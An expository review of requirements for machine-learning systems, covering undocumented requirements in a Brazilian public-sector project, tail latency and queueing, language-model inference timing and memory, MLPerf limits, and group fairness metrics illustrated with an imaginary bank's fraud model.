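Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) also draws on a project's documents. It studies a model that sorts proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, where citizens have submitted more than 60,000 public policy proposals since 2023. The first author is an engineer on the team that built the model, so the researchers had access to all 43 project documents they could find, including task descriptions, code and meeting notes. But this also meant that the first author was analysing decisions they had helped to make.

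The researchers used documents covering January 2025 to March 2026 to reconstruct 95 requirements and criteria for judging the model. The team had stated only 38 of them, or 40%, in a task description or meeting note. The rest had guided its work without anyone recording them as requirements. The team had written down six of the 12 non-functional requirements and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success. Interviews with six people involved brought up another 21 requirements and criteria, and including these lowers the written share to about a third. The exact figure depends on the researchers' broad definition of a requirement as any condition the model had to meet, and other researchers might have divided the conditions differently.

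The data scientists had developed the model in their own laboratory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run such models fastest. The state-owned company that hosts the platform had no GPUs in its production environment, so the model had to run on ordinary processors there. The team had noted limits of this kind early in the project but never made them a formal requirement. The model's output also did not fit the product, which expected three themes for each proposal, each with its own score, but received one theme with three scores.

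The team did not even have an agreed target for accuracy. One participant had expected a high success rate but admitted that nobody had defined it. Another said that people outside the team could not tell what a result meant from its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. These accounts cast doubt on whether model teams get clear requirements for accuracy. Nahar and Lewis cite eight participants who had difficulty deciding when a model was good enough. A team told to improve accuracy can therefore spend months doing so without knowing when to stop.

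Technical staff were the first to record every functional and non-functional requirement that the researchers traced, although the researchers had no documents from the government body that had approved the work. In the survey by Alves and colleagues, data scientists also often handled requirements themselves. A team in that position can reasonably write down what it knows, such as how well the model separates themes, but it may not learn about the production servers until it tries to use them.

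Ferreira and colleagues found no substantive discussion of whether the model worked worse for some groups of citizens or some ways of writing. Their interview guide did not ask about bias, so the lack of discussion is weak evidence. The small number of latency requirements in the 2021 interviews is weak evidence for the same reason.

### How far the findings agree

Researchers using different methods mostly found that practitioners name qualities besides accuracy as important, but that few describe a written limit on any of them that a model could fail. The interviews, the ratings by people from industry and the accounts of everyday practice all suggest that fairness receives particularly little attention. The findings on speed are less consistent, since many survey respondents called it critical but few interviewees described it as a requirement.

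How researchers recruited participants could bias the results in either direction. People who volunteer to discuss requirements may work for organisations that take those requirements unusually seriously, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. People who agree to an interview about problems between teams may have more problems to report, which would make the gap look larger.

The evidence on latency and memory is also old. Nahar and Lewis, Alves and colleagues, and Habibullah and colleagues all finished collecting answers by April 2022, before most companies began building products on large language models. The two recent studies concern fairness and a single public-sector project. Limits on response time and memory may have become more common now that many products depend on large, expensive models, but these studies cannot show whether they have.

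## Latency and memory use

A model team that is given a limit, such as a score within 60 milliseconds for 99% of payments, can still measure the wrong thing, because latency and memory use depend on load. A fraud model's latency may be several times higher on a busy Saturday than on a quiet night, even though it gives a payment the same score. A language model needs more memory for each conversation customers open.

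### Averages and slow requests

Throughput is the number of requests a system handles per second, and latency cannot be worked out from it alone. Suppose the bank's data scientists run the fraud model over 10,000 stored payments, on a chip that scores 16 at a time and needs 8 milliseconds for each group. The run takes five seconds, which is a throughput of 2,000 payments a second, or an average of half a millisecond per payment. But each payment takes 8 milliseconds to score, because the chip finishes all 16 in a group together. The half-millisecond average therefore doesn't show how long a shopper would wait.

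An average of the real waits is better, but it hides the slow ones. If 98 payments in 100 take 10 milliseconds and the other two take 500, the average is just under 20, well below a limit of 60. Yet at 200 payments a second, four shoppers every second wait half a second for their score. Engineers therefore report percentiles. The p95 is the time within which 95% of requests get an answer, and the p99 is the same for 99%. In this example the p95 is 10 milliseconds and the p99 is 500. Latency at the slow end of the range is called tail latency, and MIT's *Recitation 8* course notes give the 99th and 99.9th percentiles as common places to measure it.

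Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, trace some server delays to background programs that use little computing power on average but cause interruptions of several milliseconds when they run. They consider it impractical to remove every cause of delay from a large system, especially where programs share machines, and recommend software that can tolerate delays.

Rare delays become more common when one answer depends on several machines. The bank's fraud check might fetch the histories of the customer, the card and the device from three databases at once, and it must wait for the slowest. If each database is independently slow for 1% of requests, about 3% of payments (1 − 0.99³) are held up. With 100 databases, the share would be 63%. Similarly, a customer who makes 100 card payments a year, each with a 1% chance of being slow, would have a 63% chance of at least one slow payment,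 even if the bank met its target throughout. The essay *Tail Scale* describes how a system can meet its percentile targets while a significant share of its clients experience delays.

A large service can therefore need a stricter percentile. According to AWS's *Innovating with ML at scale using Amazon EKS with Booking.com*, a supplier's account of a customer's project, Booking.com's search ranking answers 99.9% of requests within 40 milliseconds and handles up to 250,000 requests a second. If that percentage holds at peak load, up to 250 requests a second still take longer than 40 milliseconds.

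The sum of the percentiles of separate steps can also be far below or far above the percentile of the whole. Suppose a lookup and a scoring step each usually take 10 milliseconds but sometimes 100, independently of one another. If each is slow for 0.8% of payments, each has a p99 of 10 milliseconds, and the sum is 20. But about 1.6% of payments are slow in at least one step, so the p99 of the whole is 110. If each step is slow for 1.2% of payments instead, each has a p99 of 100 and the sum is 200, but the p99 of the whole is still 110 because a payment is almost never slow in both steps. The bank derived its 60 milliseconds by subtracting 90 from 150. That can serve as a plan, but the bank has to check it by timing whole approvals and taking the percentile of the totals.

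### The same model under different loads

Waiting in line adds to latency, and the line depends on how many payments arrive. Suppose one copy of the fraud model needs 5 milliseconds on average to score a payment, so that it could score 200 a second if it never stood idle. Payments arrive at random, and the scoring times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). For this simple queue, mathematicians have an exact formula:

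p99 in seconds = 4.6 ÷ (200 − payments per second)

The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, and it would be 3.0 for the p95.

| Payments per second | Time the model is busy | Average latency | p99 | Within 60 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 ms | 46 ms | yes |
| 150 | 75% | 20 ms | 92 ms | no |
| 180 | 90% | 50 ms | 230 ms | no |

All three rows use the same model and machine. An 80% increase in payments makes the p99 five times as long, but the average would look acceptable even in the last row. A data scientist who times the model on an idle machine would see the 5-millisecond average at any hour.

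The formula also gives the highest load at which one copy meets the limit, about 123 payments a second. The payments team needs this kind of figure when it buys servers. At the bank's stated load of 200 payments a second, one copy could not keep up, but two copies with half the payments each would have a p99 of 46 milliseconds. On the last Friday before Christmas, with 400 payments a second, three copies that each received a random third of the payments would fail with a p99 of 69 milliseconds. Three copies that took payments from one shared queue would pass with a p99 of about 30 milliseconds, because no payment would wait behind a slow one while another copy was idle. The data scientists may have no say in which arrangement the bank uses.

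A fraud model does much the same arithmetic for every payment, so its scoring times vary less than the formula assumes. If every score took exactly 5 milliseconds, the average time in the queue would halve. Payments can also bunch together, for example when a concert ends, which makes the queue longer. The formula shows how steeply latency rises as a machine fills up, but the bank would still need to measure the actual times.

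### Scoring in batches

Chips such as GPUs can process a group of inputs, called a batch, at once. The chip that scores 16 payments in 8 milliseconds might need 5 for a single payment, so using batches of 16 raises its throughput from 200 payments a second to 2,000. However, the first payment in each batch has to wait for the other fifteen. If payments arrive at 200 a second, the other fifteen take 75 milliseconds to arrive on average, so the first payment gets its score after about 83 milliseconds and misses the limit. At 1,000 a second, the batch fills in 15 milliseconds on average, and the first payment gets its score after about 23.

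The bank can avoid the long wait by starting a batch after, say, 10 milliseconds with whatever payments have arrived. A latency figure is hard to interpret without the batch size and the load, so the requirement should state both.

### How long a language model takes

The bank's assistant writes its reply as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than returning one score. It works in two phases. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) defines prefill as the phase in which the model processes the whole input at once, so a longer question takes more time, and decode as the phase in which it produces new tokens one at a time.

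Each phase has its own measure. Time to first token runs from the request to the first piece of the reply. Time per output token is the average gap between the pieces after that. Together they give the time for the full reply:

total time = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per output token

If the assistant starts after half a second and then needs 20 milliseconds per token, a reply of 300 tokens takes about 6.5 seconds. If the bank streams the text, showing it as the model writes it, the customer begins reading after half a second. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at six tokens a second. It also lists the time to the last token, for uses where half an answer is not much help. The bank would need that measure if its software checked every reply for wrong fees before showing it, because the customer would then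 see nothing until the model had finished.

*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), which compares two programs for running language models, defines time to first token to include both the wait for admission and the prefill. A request queued behind other work can therefore have a long time to first token even if the machine processes it quickly once it is admitted.

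Reasoning models complicate the measurement of time to first token because they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and some suppliers hide those steps. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore adds a time to first visible token. If the assistant wrote 500 hidden tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the customer would wait more than ten seconds to see any text, while the supplier could truthfully report a first token after half a second.

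The second measure is an average, so it can hide a long pause. A reply of 201 tokens with an average gap of 20 milliseconds might have flowed evenly, or it might have had 199 gaps of 10 milliseconds and a two-second pause in the middle of a sentence. A requirement on the pace of a reply should therefore also limit the longest gap or a high percentile of the gaps.

### What fills the memory

A model needs memory for its weights (the parameters it learned), for the intermediate results of the current calculation, and, if it is a language model, for the KV cache. The intermediate results take up more memory as the batch size grows. Peak memory use matters more than average use because a program that runs out of memory even briefly may crash.

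The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A hypothetical language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes. A model the size of Ant International's fraud model, with 6.9 billion parameters, would need about 14 gigabytes at the same precision, nearly three times the 5 gigabytes that the bank allows for each copy of its own model. Quantisation, which stores the numbers with fewer bits, would shrink either model, but it can also change the answers, possibly more for some groups of people than for others.

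The KV cache exists because a language model looks back at the earlier text for every token it writes. For each earlier token, each layer of the model has calculated a key, which helps later tokens find relevant text, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Recalculating them all for every new token would be very slow, so the model stores them. Each layer keeps several sets side by side, one for each KV head, and the head size is the number of entries in a single key or value. This gives:

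cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per value

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Suppose the invented model has 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per value. Each token then takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens, including the instructions, the help pages and the reply, takes 1 gibibyte, or about 1.07 gigabytes.

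If the bank runs this model on a card with 24 gigabytes, 8 remain after the weights are loaded, which is enough for seven such conversations. Seven would leave only half a gigabyte for working memory and everything else, so six is a safer plan. The number depends heavily on length, since the same 8 gigabytes would hold about 60 conversations of 1,000 tokens but only one of 32,000. A requirement that the assistant serve seven customers at once is therefore incomplete unless it states how long their conversations may be.

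When the memory is full, the next customer's request has to wait for space, which lengthens the time to first token. A supplier's engineers would miss this delay if they looked only at the model's speed.

The cache also affects the pace of a reply. According to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards but gives its drafts no official standing, a machine's memory speed limits the decode phase more than its calculating speed does. Say the bank's card reads 800 gigabytes a second. For each token it has to read the 16 gigabytes of weights and the conversation's cache, which takes about 21 milliseconds, so one customer gets 47 tokens a second. With seven conversations in a batch, the card reads the weights once for all of them and then seven caches. That takes about 29 milliseconds, so each customer gets 34 tokens a second. Each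 customer loses about a quarter of the speed, but the card's total output rises fivefold, to nearly 240 tokens a second. Since 34 tokens a second is still far above reading speed, batching suits a chat window, but it might not suit a program that has to wait for the full reply.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Teams often know a model's parameter count before they have a machine to test it on, and estimate its speed and memory needs from that. The count is a fair guide to the size of the weights, given the number of bytes per parameter, but it can be a very poor guide to speed. For example, MLCommons (2026), an industry body that runs tests of AI systems, says in its description of a new benchmark that the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are active for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a few of its many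 parts for each token.

GPT-OSS 120B should be somewhat faster per token than the invented model with 8 billion parameters if we compare active parameters, but about 15 times slower if we compare total parameters. It has to keep all 117 billion parameters in memory, which takes some 234 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it would not fit on the bank's card. No single parameter count is therefore enough to estimate both speed and memory use. Counting the calculations per token can also mislead, because the decode phase is usually limited by reading memory rather than by calculation.

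Parameter counts also don't include the cache. If the invented model had 32 KV heads instead of 8, its parameter count would change far less than its cache, which would be four times as large, so the card would hold one long conversation instead of seven.

### The limits in MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is MLCommons' standard set of speed tests. Each test fixes a model, a dataset and an accuracy target, and companies submit the speeds their machines reach. The latest round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with entries from a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). MLCommons published the limits below for GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 with version 6.0 in spring 2026. The limits for the two Llama models come from its descriptions of their tests.

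| Model and setting | Time to first token | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 s | 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 s | 80 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, server | 2 s | 100 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 6 s | 175 ms |

MLCommons applies such limits at the 99th percentile and sends requests at random intervals, as in the bank's queue. The limits are agreed compromises that vary with the model and the task. For the largest Llama model, MLCommons chose six seconds to balance the demands of long texts against usability. The server settings require speeds from slightly below reading speed to about twice reading speed. The interactive limit of 15 milliseconds per token requires about 67 tokens a second, or eleven times reading speed, which only makes sense if people don't read most of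 the output or if another program uses it. In the GPT-OSS speed test, a reply of average length (1,250 tokens) that just met both limits would take about 21 seconds in the interactive setting and 103 seconds in the server setting.

A company could make a model faster by having it reason less or give shorter answers. MLCommons measures the speed of GPT-OSS 120B on summaries of medical articles but its accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and coding, so it added two checks. One tests the model's accuracy in the configuration used for the speed test. The other requires the average answer length to stay within 10% of the reference version's.

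Some MLPerf settings, such as single-stream, involve no queue. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the single-stream test program sends each request as soon as the machine has finished the last one, and the result is the 90th-percentile latency. That suits a phone with one user. The fraud model from the queueing table would get the same result whatever its load in use, because requests in this test never wait.

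Version 6.1 adds a test that times a chain of models as it finds passages in a collection of documents and writes an answer from them. The bank's assistant does much the same with its help pages, so this test is closer to the bank's situation than a test of the language model alone. The bank still could not copy the figures into its own plans because, as Digital Matters points out, submitters tune their software for the test and a supplier's API adds its own queues. Software makes a large difference even on the same chips, as Rißka concludes in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* from the round's results for AMD, Intel and Nvidia. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the previous round's headline results only partly comparable, because the three companies chose different configurations, models and scenarios to highlight.

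A single limit also tests a machine at only one level of load. MLCommons' newer MLPerf Endpoints measures throughput, time to first token and pace at many levels of concurrency, which is the number of requests open at once. One reason MLCommons gives is that "latency always explodes as utilization peaks", as it does in the bank's queueing table. MLCommons released a demonstration version in March 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) announced its version 1.0 results on 16 November. A buyer like the bank could look up the results at the level of concurrency that matches its busiest hour.

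### Errors in the measuring

Benchmark programs can cause the delays they report. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) examines widely used programs that send test requests to a language model and time the answers. Many of these programs run as a single process in Python, which normally lets only one part of a process run at a time, so each arriving token has to wait until the program is free to record its time.

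The Google engineers Chandrasekar and Kramberger treat the test program as a queue with random arrivals and one server, like the queue of the bank's payments waiting for the fraud model, except that processing times may follow any pattern. Suppose the program needs 30 microseconds per token, and so can handle about 33,000 tokens a second. With 500 replies open at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, it keeps up and adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to each token's time. With 700 replies, 35,000 tokens arrive every second, and the queue inside the test program grows for as long as the load lasts. After ten seconds, the program records each token about half a second late. An engineer who trusted the result might buy more machines for a model that was already fast enough. Chandrasekar and Kramberger's remedy is to spread the test program over several processes.

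They also propose a new measure, which divides the time for the whole reply, including the initial wait, by the number of tokens. Nobody can improve it by shifting time between the wait and the rest of the reply. But it gives the same 20 milliseconds per token to a 1,000-token reply that starts at once and arrives steadily over 20 seconds, and to one that starts after 10 seconds and arrives over the next 10. It is therefore better suited to comparing servers than to judging how a customer would feel about the wait.

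Results also depend on where latency is measured. In IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), also a draft, time to first token includes the network, gateway, firewall, queue and prefill when measured at the customer's end, but only the queue and prefill when measured at the machine. The supplier might report 300 milliseconds at the machine and the bank 900 at its own end, and both could be right. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026) also lists failed and cut-off replies among the open measurement problems. If the bank leaves unanswered requests out of its figures, the worst waits disappear from the tail.

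### What delay costs

Latency limits should reflect how waiting affects people, which companies have tested directly for web pages. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) summarises an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately slowed its service. Increasing latency by about 30% lowered conversion, the rate at which visitors make a booking, by about 0.5%, which the company considered a relevant cost. A more accurate model can therefore lose some or all of the benefit of its accuracy if it takes longer to answer.

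In classic research on computer use, a response feels immediate within a tenth of a second, a delay of up to one second preserves the user's train of thought, and attention drifts after ten. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether these thresholds apply to language models. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with an AI assistant whose first token appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, with the rest of the text following at a fixed pace. People did not use the assistant differently when it was slower, but those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the machine was deliberating.

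It would be rash for the bank to slow its assistant down on that evidence. The participants had tasks to complete, so they could not give up and telephone a call centre. Long waits also made some of them frustrated or doubtful of the system's reliability. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested delays in conversations with virtual characters driven by a language model. Participants found slower characters less engaging and less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the characters that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds.

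*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a larger study, observed people who were free to leave. It used records from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Long answers take longer to write and may also be better, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would not isolate the effect of waiting. The researchers therefore compared each answer's time with the usual time for that model and length, and used only the part of the difference that came from congestion at the model's provider that day.

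Across 324,029 conversations, the researchers detected no effect of an answer's speed on the votes it received. But each doubling of the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Visitors were about equally likely to continue across the fastest 80%, where the typical wait for both complete answers ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, but were 3.6 points less likely to continue in the slowest tenth, where it was 111 seconds. More than four million ChatGPT replies from another collection, in which users had one model and did not vote, showed a similar pattern.

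These times cover the whole answer, so they do not show how long the bank's customers would tolerate an empty window before a reply starts. They suggest that the last few seconds of a long reply matter less than avoiding the occasional wait of a minute or more, which supports setting a limit on tail latency.

Chen and colleagues also found that voters were less likely to prefer an answer when it appeared almost instantly. From March 2026, compar:IA stored some answers and sometimes, at random, showed a stored one instead of asking the model again. A typical stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds. The 265 texts that received votes both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when visitors watched them appear gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial or incorrect more often.

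The bank might well store answers to common questions about fees to save money and time. Its customers would see one answer instead of two side by side, so the penalty for stored answers would probably be smaller. On compar:IA, stored answers received fewer approving reactions even when both answers on the screen were stored, but the drop was about half as large as when the other answer was fresh. If the bank asks people to rate the quality of its assistant's answers, it should show every answer at the same pace, or it may mistake a difference in delivery for a difference in accuracy.

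### What the model team can test alone

The bank's data scientists can measure the fraud model's peak memory themselves if they know the largest batch it must handle. They can also time single requests if they have a machine like the production servers. Once somebody has told them the load, they can test the effect of queueing by sending the model 200 artificial payments a second at random intervals and recording the p99 latency. These tests would already have shown that one copy of the model is not enough.

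Tests that run the model alone on artificial payments don't measure the rest of the approval, because those payments do not wait for the history lookup, cross the network or compete with the balance software for the same server. To include these steps, the payments team has to put the model into the product and test the whole approval process, preferably against limits that the operations staff will keep monitoring after release (companies often call them service-level objectives).

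Parts of a system that seem to work separately can still cause delays together, as happened on the compar:IA website. Until October 2026, when its server waited for a slow model, "every other visitor's request waited too", as the developers later put it. Timing each model separately would have shown which were slow, but not that visitors to a fast model were waiting for a slow one. The stored answers had a similar fault. The developers had programmed short pauses so that a stored answer would appear gradually, like a fresh one. When the website showed it beside another model's answer, each piece of text from the other model cut the current pause short.

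The bank can measure its assistant's memory use only if it runs the model on its own machines. If the supplier runs it, the bank can time replies from outside, but those times also depend on the load from the supplier's other customers. Chen and colleagues could use congestion in their study because the same model took longer on some days than on others to produce answers of the same length. One afternoon of timing before signing the contract would miss this variation, so the bank has to keep timing replies after launch, at busy hours and on different days.

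## Fairness

Anyone with a clock and a realistic stream of test payments can time the bank's fraud model, but to measure its fairness, somebody first has to decide which customers to compare and on which rate. There are several reasonable rates, and in most real situations no model can equalise all of them.

### What an overall rate hides

Suppose the bank tests a new version of the fraud model on 105,000 honest payments. Recent immigrants (group B) made 5,000 of them, and all other customers (group A) made the other 100,000.

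| | Honest payments | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100,000 | 500 | 0.50% |
| Group B | 5,000 | 50 | 1.00% |
| All customers | 105,000 | 550 | 0.52% |

The model's overall rate of refusing honest payments is almost the same as its rate for group A, but it is twice as likely to refuse an honest payment from group B as one from group A, which exceeds the bank's limit of 1.5 times. Even if the model refused 5% of group B's honest payments, the overall rate would rise only to 0.71%.

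### Ways to compare groups

The model's false positive rate is the share of honest payments that it flags as fraud and the bank refuses, and its false negative rate is the share of frauds that it misses. Many definitions of fairness use these rates. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 fairness metrics. Most of the common measures for groups belong to one of three families.

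| Measure | What must match between groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | the share of all payments that the model refuses | statistical parity, demographic parity |
| Equal error rates | the share of honest payments refused and the share of frauds missed | equalised odds, error rate balance |
| Equal meaning of a score | the share of payments with a given score that turn out to be fraudulent | calibration, or predictive parity when it concerns only the refused payments |

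Equal selection rates do not measure whether the refusals were correct. If criminals steal group B's card details more often, even a perfect model would refuse a larger share of group B's payments and fail this test. The measure makes more sense for hiring or university admissions, where an organisation may want, or be legally required, to select similar proportions of each group.

Equal error rates depend on the true outcomes, and a team can require equality for only one type of error. The bank's limit of 1.5 applies to the false positive rate and not to missed frauds. A related measure, equal opportunity, requires that people who deserve the good outcome get it equally often in every group. For the fraud model the good outcome is approval, so equal opportunity means equal rates of wrongful refusal. In other fields "positive" often refers to the good outcome, so two teams can think they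 disagree when they are only using different labels.

Whether a score means the same thing for every group matters to the people who act on it. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of fraud for group A but 50% for group B, staff reviewing payments would have good reason to treat the same score differently depending on the customer's group.

All of these are measures of group fairness. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar results, whatever the averages for their groups. The bank could refuse 0.5% of honest payments in each group and still treat two almost identical customers differently. It could not solve this just by removing the immigration date from the model's inputs, because other inputs, such as frequent payments abroad, carry much of the same information. Individual fairness is difficult to apply because someone has to decide who counts as similar.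 *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, lists sensitivity to this definition among the disadvantages of individual fairness.

Representational harm concerns how a system portrays people. The bank's assistant might give a married woman correct information about her account but suggest that she check with her husband. Comparing refusals or wrong answers would not reveal that stereotype. The fraud model only returns a number, so the bank needs to look for this kind of harm in the assistant.

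### Why the measures conflict

Three quantities describe how the fraud model works for one group:

- p is the group's fraud rate, the share of its payments that are fraudulent.
- PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of refused payments that really are fraudulent, which data scientists also call precision.
- FNR is the false negative rate, which equals one minus recall.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the fact that these three numbers determine the false positive rate (FPR):

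FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting payments. Out of N payments, pN are fraudulent, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every fraud it catches, it refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV honest payments. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of honest payments refused. Dividing this by the number of honest payments, (1 − p)N, cancels N and gives the formula.

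Suppose the model has a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, but fraud is twice as common in group B. For 10,000 payments from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 1% | 2% |
| Frauds | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 80 | 160 |
| Honest payments refused | 80 | 160 |
| All honest payments | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal PPV), and the model misses the same share of frauds in each (equal FNR). Yet honest customers in group B are twice as likely to be refused. As long as the fraud rates differ, retraining cannot close this gap without making PPV or FNR unequal. Real fraud rates are much lower than 1%, but honest customers in group B still face twice the risk at lower rates.

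If the bank required a false positive rate of 0.8% for group B, it could refuse only 79 of that group's honest payments. Keeping PPV at 0.5 would then mean catching only 79 of the 200 frauds, so the model would miss 60% of them instead of 20%. Keeping FNR at 0.2 would raise PPV to 0.67, which would require the model to separate fraud from honest payments better for group B than for group A. The bank could also equalise the rates by refusing about 80 more honest payments from group A, but that would help nobody.

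Setting a different threshold for each group is a common way to equalise error rates. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a threshold of 0.50 for everyone gives false positive rates of 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes both its error rates nearly equal to the first group's. But by calculation, the second group's positive predictive value then falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's stays at 73.1%. The approach also treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which may be unlawful.

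Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk score. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the dispute was over which measure should count. In the data for Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a program that satisfied Northpointe's test had to have unequal error rates.

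*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. It requires scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be the same across groups, both for people who have the property in question (here, fraud) and for people who do not. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the property is equally common in both groups (equal base rates). The paper also proves that a method that nearly meets the conditions must be close to one of those two cases.

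The conflict is less severe in practice if a team allows some inequality. With equal PPV and FNR, the ratio of the false positive rates is close to the ratio of the fraud rates. The bank could therefore keep PPV and FNR equal and still meet its limit of 1.5 if fraud were no more than about 1.5 times as common in group B. It would need accurate fraud rates, though, and if staff have investigated group B's payments more closely in the past, they will have found a larger share of its fraud.

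A group's false positive rate can also fall without the group being treated any better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that the rate for a group of defendants falls if the number who do not reoffend grows while the number wrongly detained stays the same. If customers in group B made 5,000 new card payments for bus tickets and the model approved them all, their false positive rate would drop from 1.0% to 0.5%, equal to group A's. The model would still refuse the same 50 legitimate payments. The bank should therefore also compare the groups' rates within each type of payment.

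### Who could choose the measure

Chen, Zhang and colleagues define a fairness bug as a mismatch between the fairness conditions that software meets and those required of it, so somebody must choose a condition before a tester can find a bug. Fairness software still requires this choice. For example, IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers more than 70 metrics, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025). Mim also found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects.

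A fairness requirement can start from the harm each kind of error does. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) works through several uses of risk scores in hospitals. When a score decides which patients get extra support after going home, a false alarm wastes a nurse's visit, while a miss leaves a sick patient without help, so the paper gives priority to equal rates of missed cases across groups. At a bank that screens payments for fraud, a wrongful refusal can leave a customer unable to pay for her shopping, whereas the bank will usually refund a missed fraud. The bank can reasonably put wrongful refusals first and set a looser limit on the gap in missed frauds.

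AI specialists usually choose the fairness measure. Luo and colleagues write that specialists tend to favour popular measures that are easy to calculate, and sometimes reuse whatever their organisation used before. They gave a credit-rating model and its results to people without AI expertise and analysed the choices of 26 of them. The favourite measure was counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the result would change if only the person's group changed. None of the 26 chose demographic parity, one of the measures that specialists use most. Twenty used different measures for different characteristics, and their limits on inequality were generally stricter than the usual ones. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people invented criteria for credit rating, some about the results and some about the procedure. These studies are too small to show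 what customers in general want, but they suggest that customers may not share the specialists' preferences.

American lenders have had to consider fairness for decades because the law forbids discrimination in credit. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every participant at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. The lenders measured disparities in different ways, which participants blamed on a lack of clear guidance from regulators. When a team found a less discriminatory model, the business side decided whether to use it. Some firms would not accept any loss of accuracy, and one participant described the question of how much to give up as a major source of stress.

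At the imaginary bank, the data scientists can calculate how many missed frauds and wrongful refusals each measure would cause. The head of compliance would choose better if she first saw those calculations and heard from customers in group B.

### How many payments a test needs

Group B's rate of 1.0% comes from only 50 refusals, so chance affects it. The approximation used for survey percentages gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. This excludes group A's 0.5%, so the bank can be fairly sure that the model refuses the two groups' payments at different rates. With only 500 payments from group B and five refusals, the rate would still be 1.0%, but the interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.9%, so the true rate could easily be 0.5%. The approximation is poor for as few as five refusals,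 but an exact method gives about 0.3% to 2.3%, which also includes 0.5%.

Even 5,000 payments are not quite enough to tell whether the model breaks the bank's limit. The limit, 1.5 times group A's rate, is 0.75%, just inside the interval. With 10,000 payments and the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the head of compliance could reject the model with some confidence.

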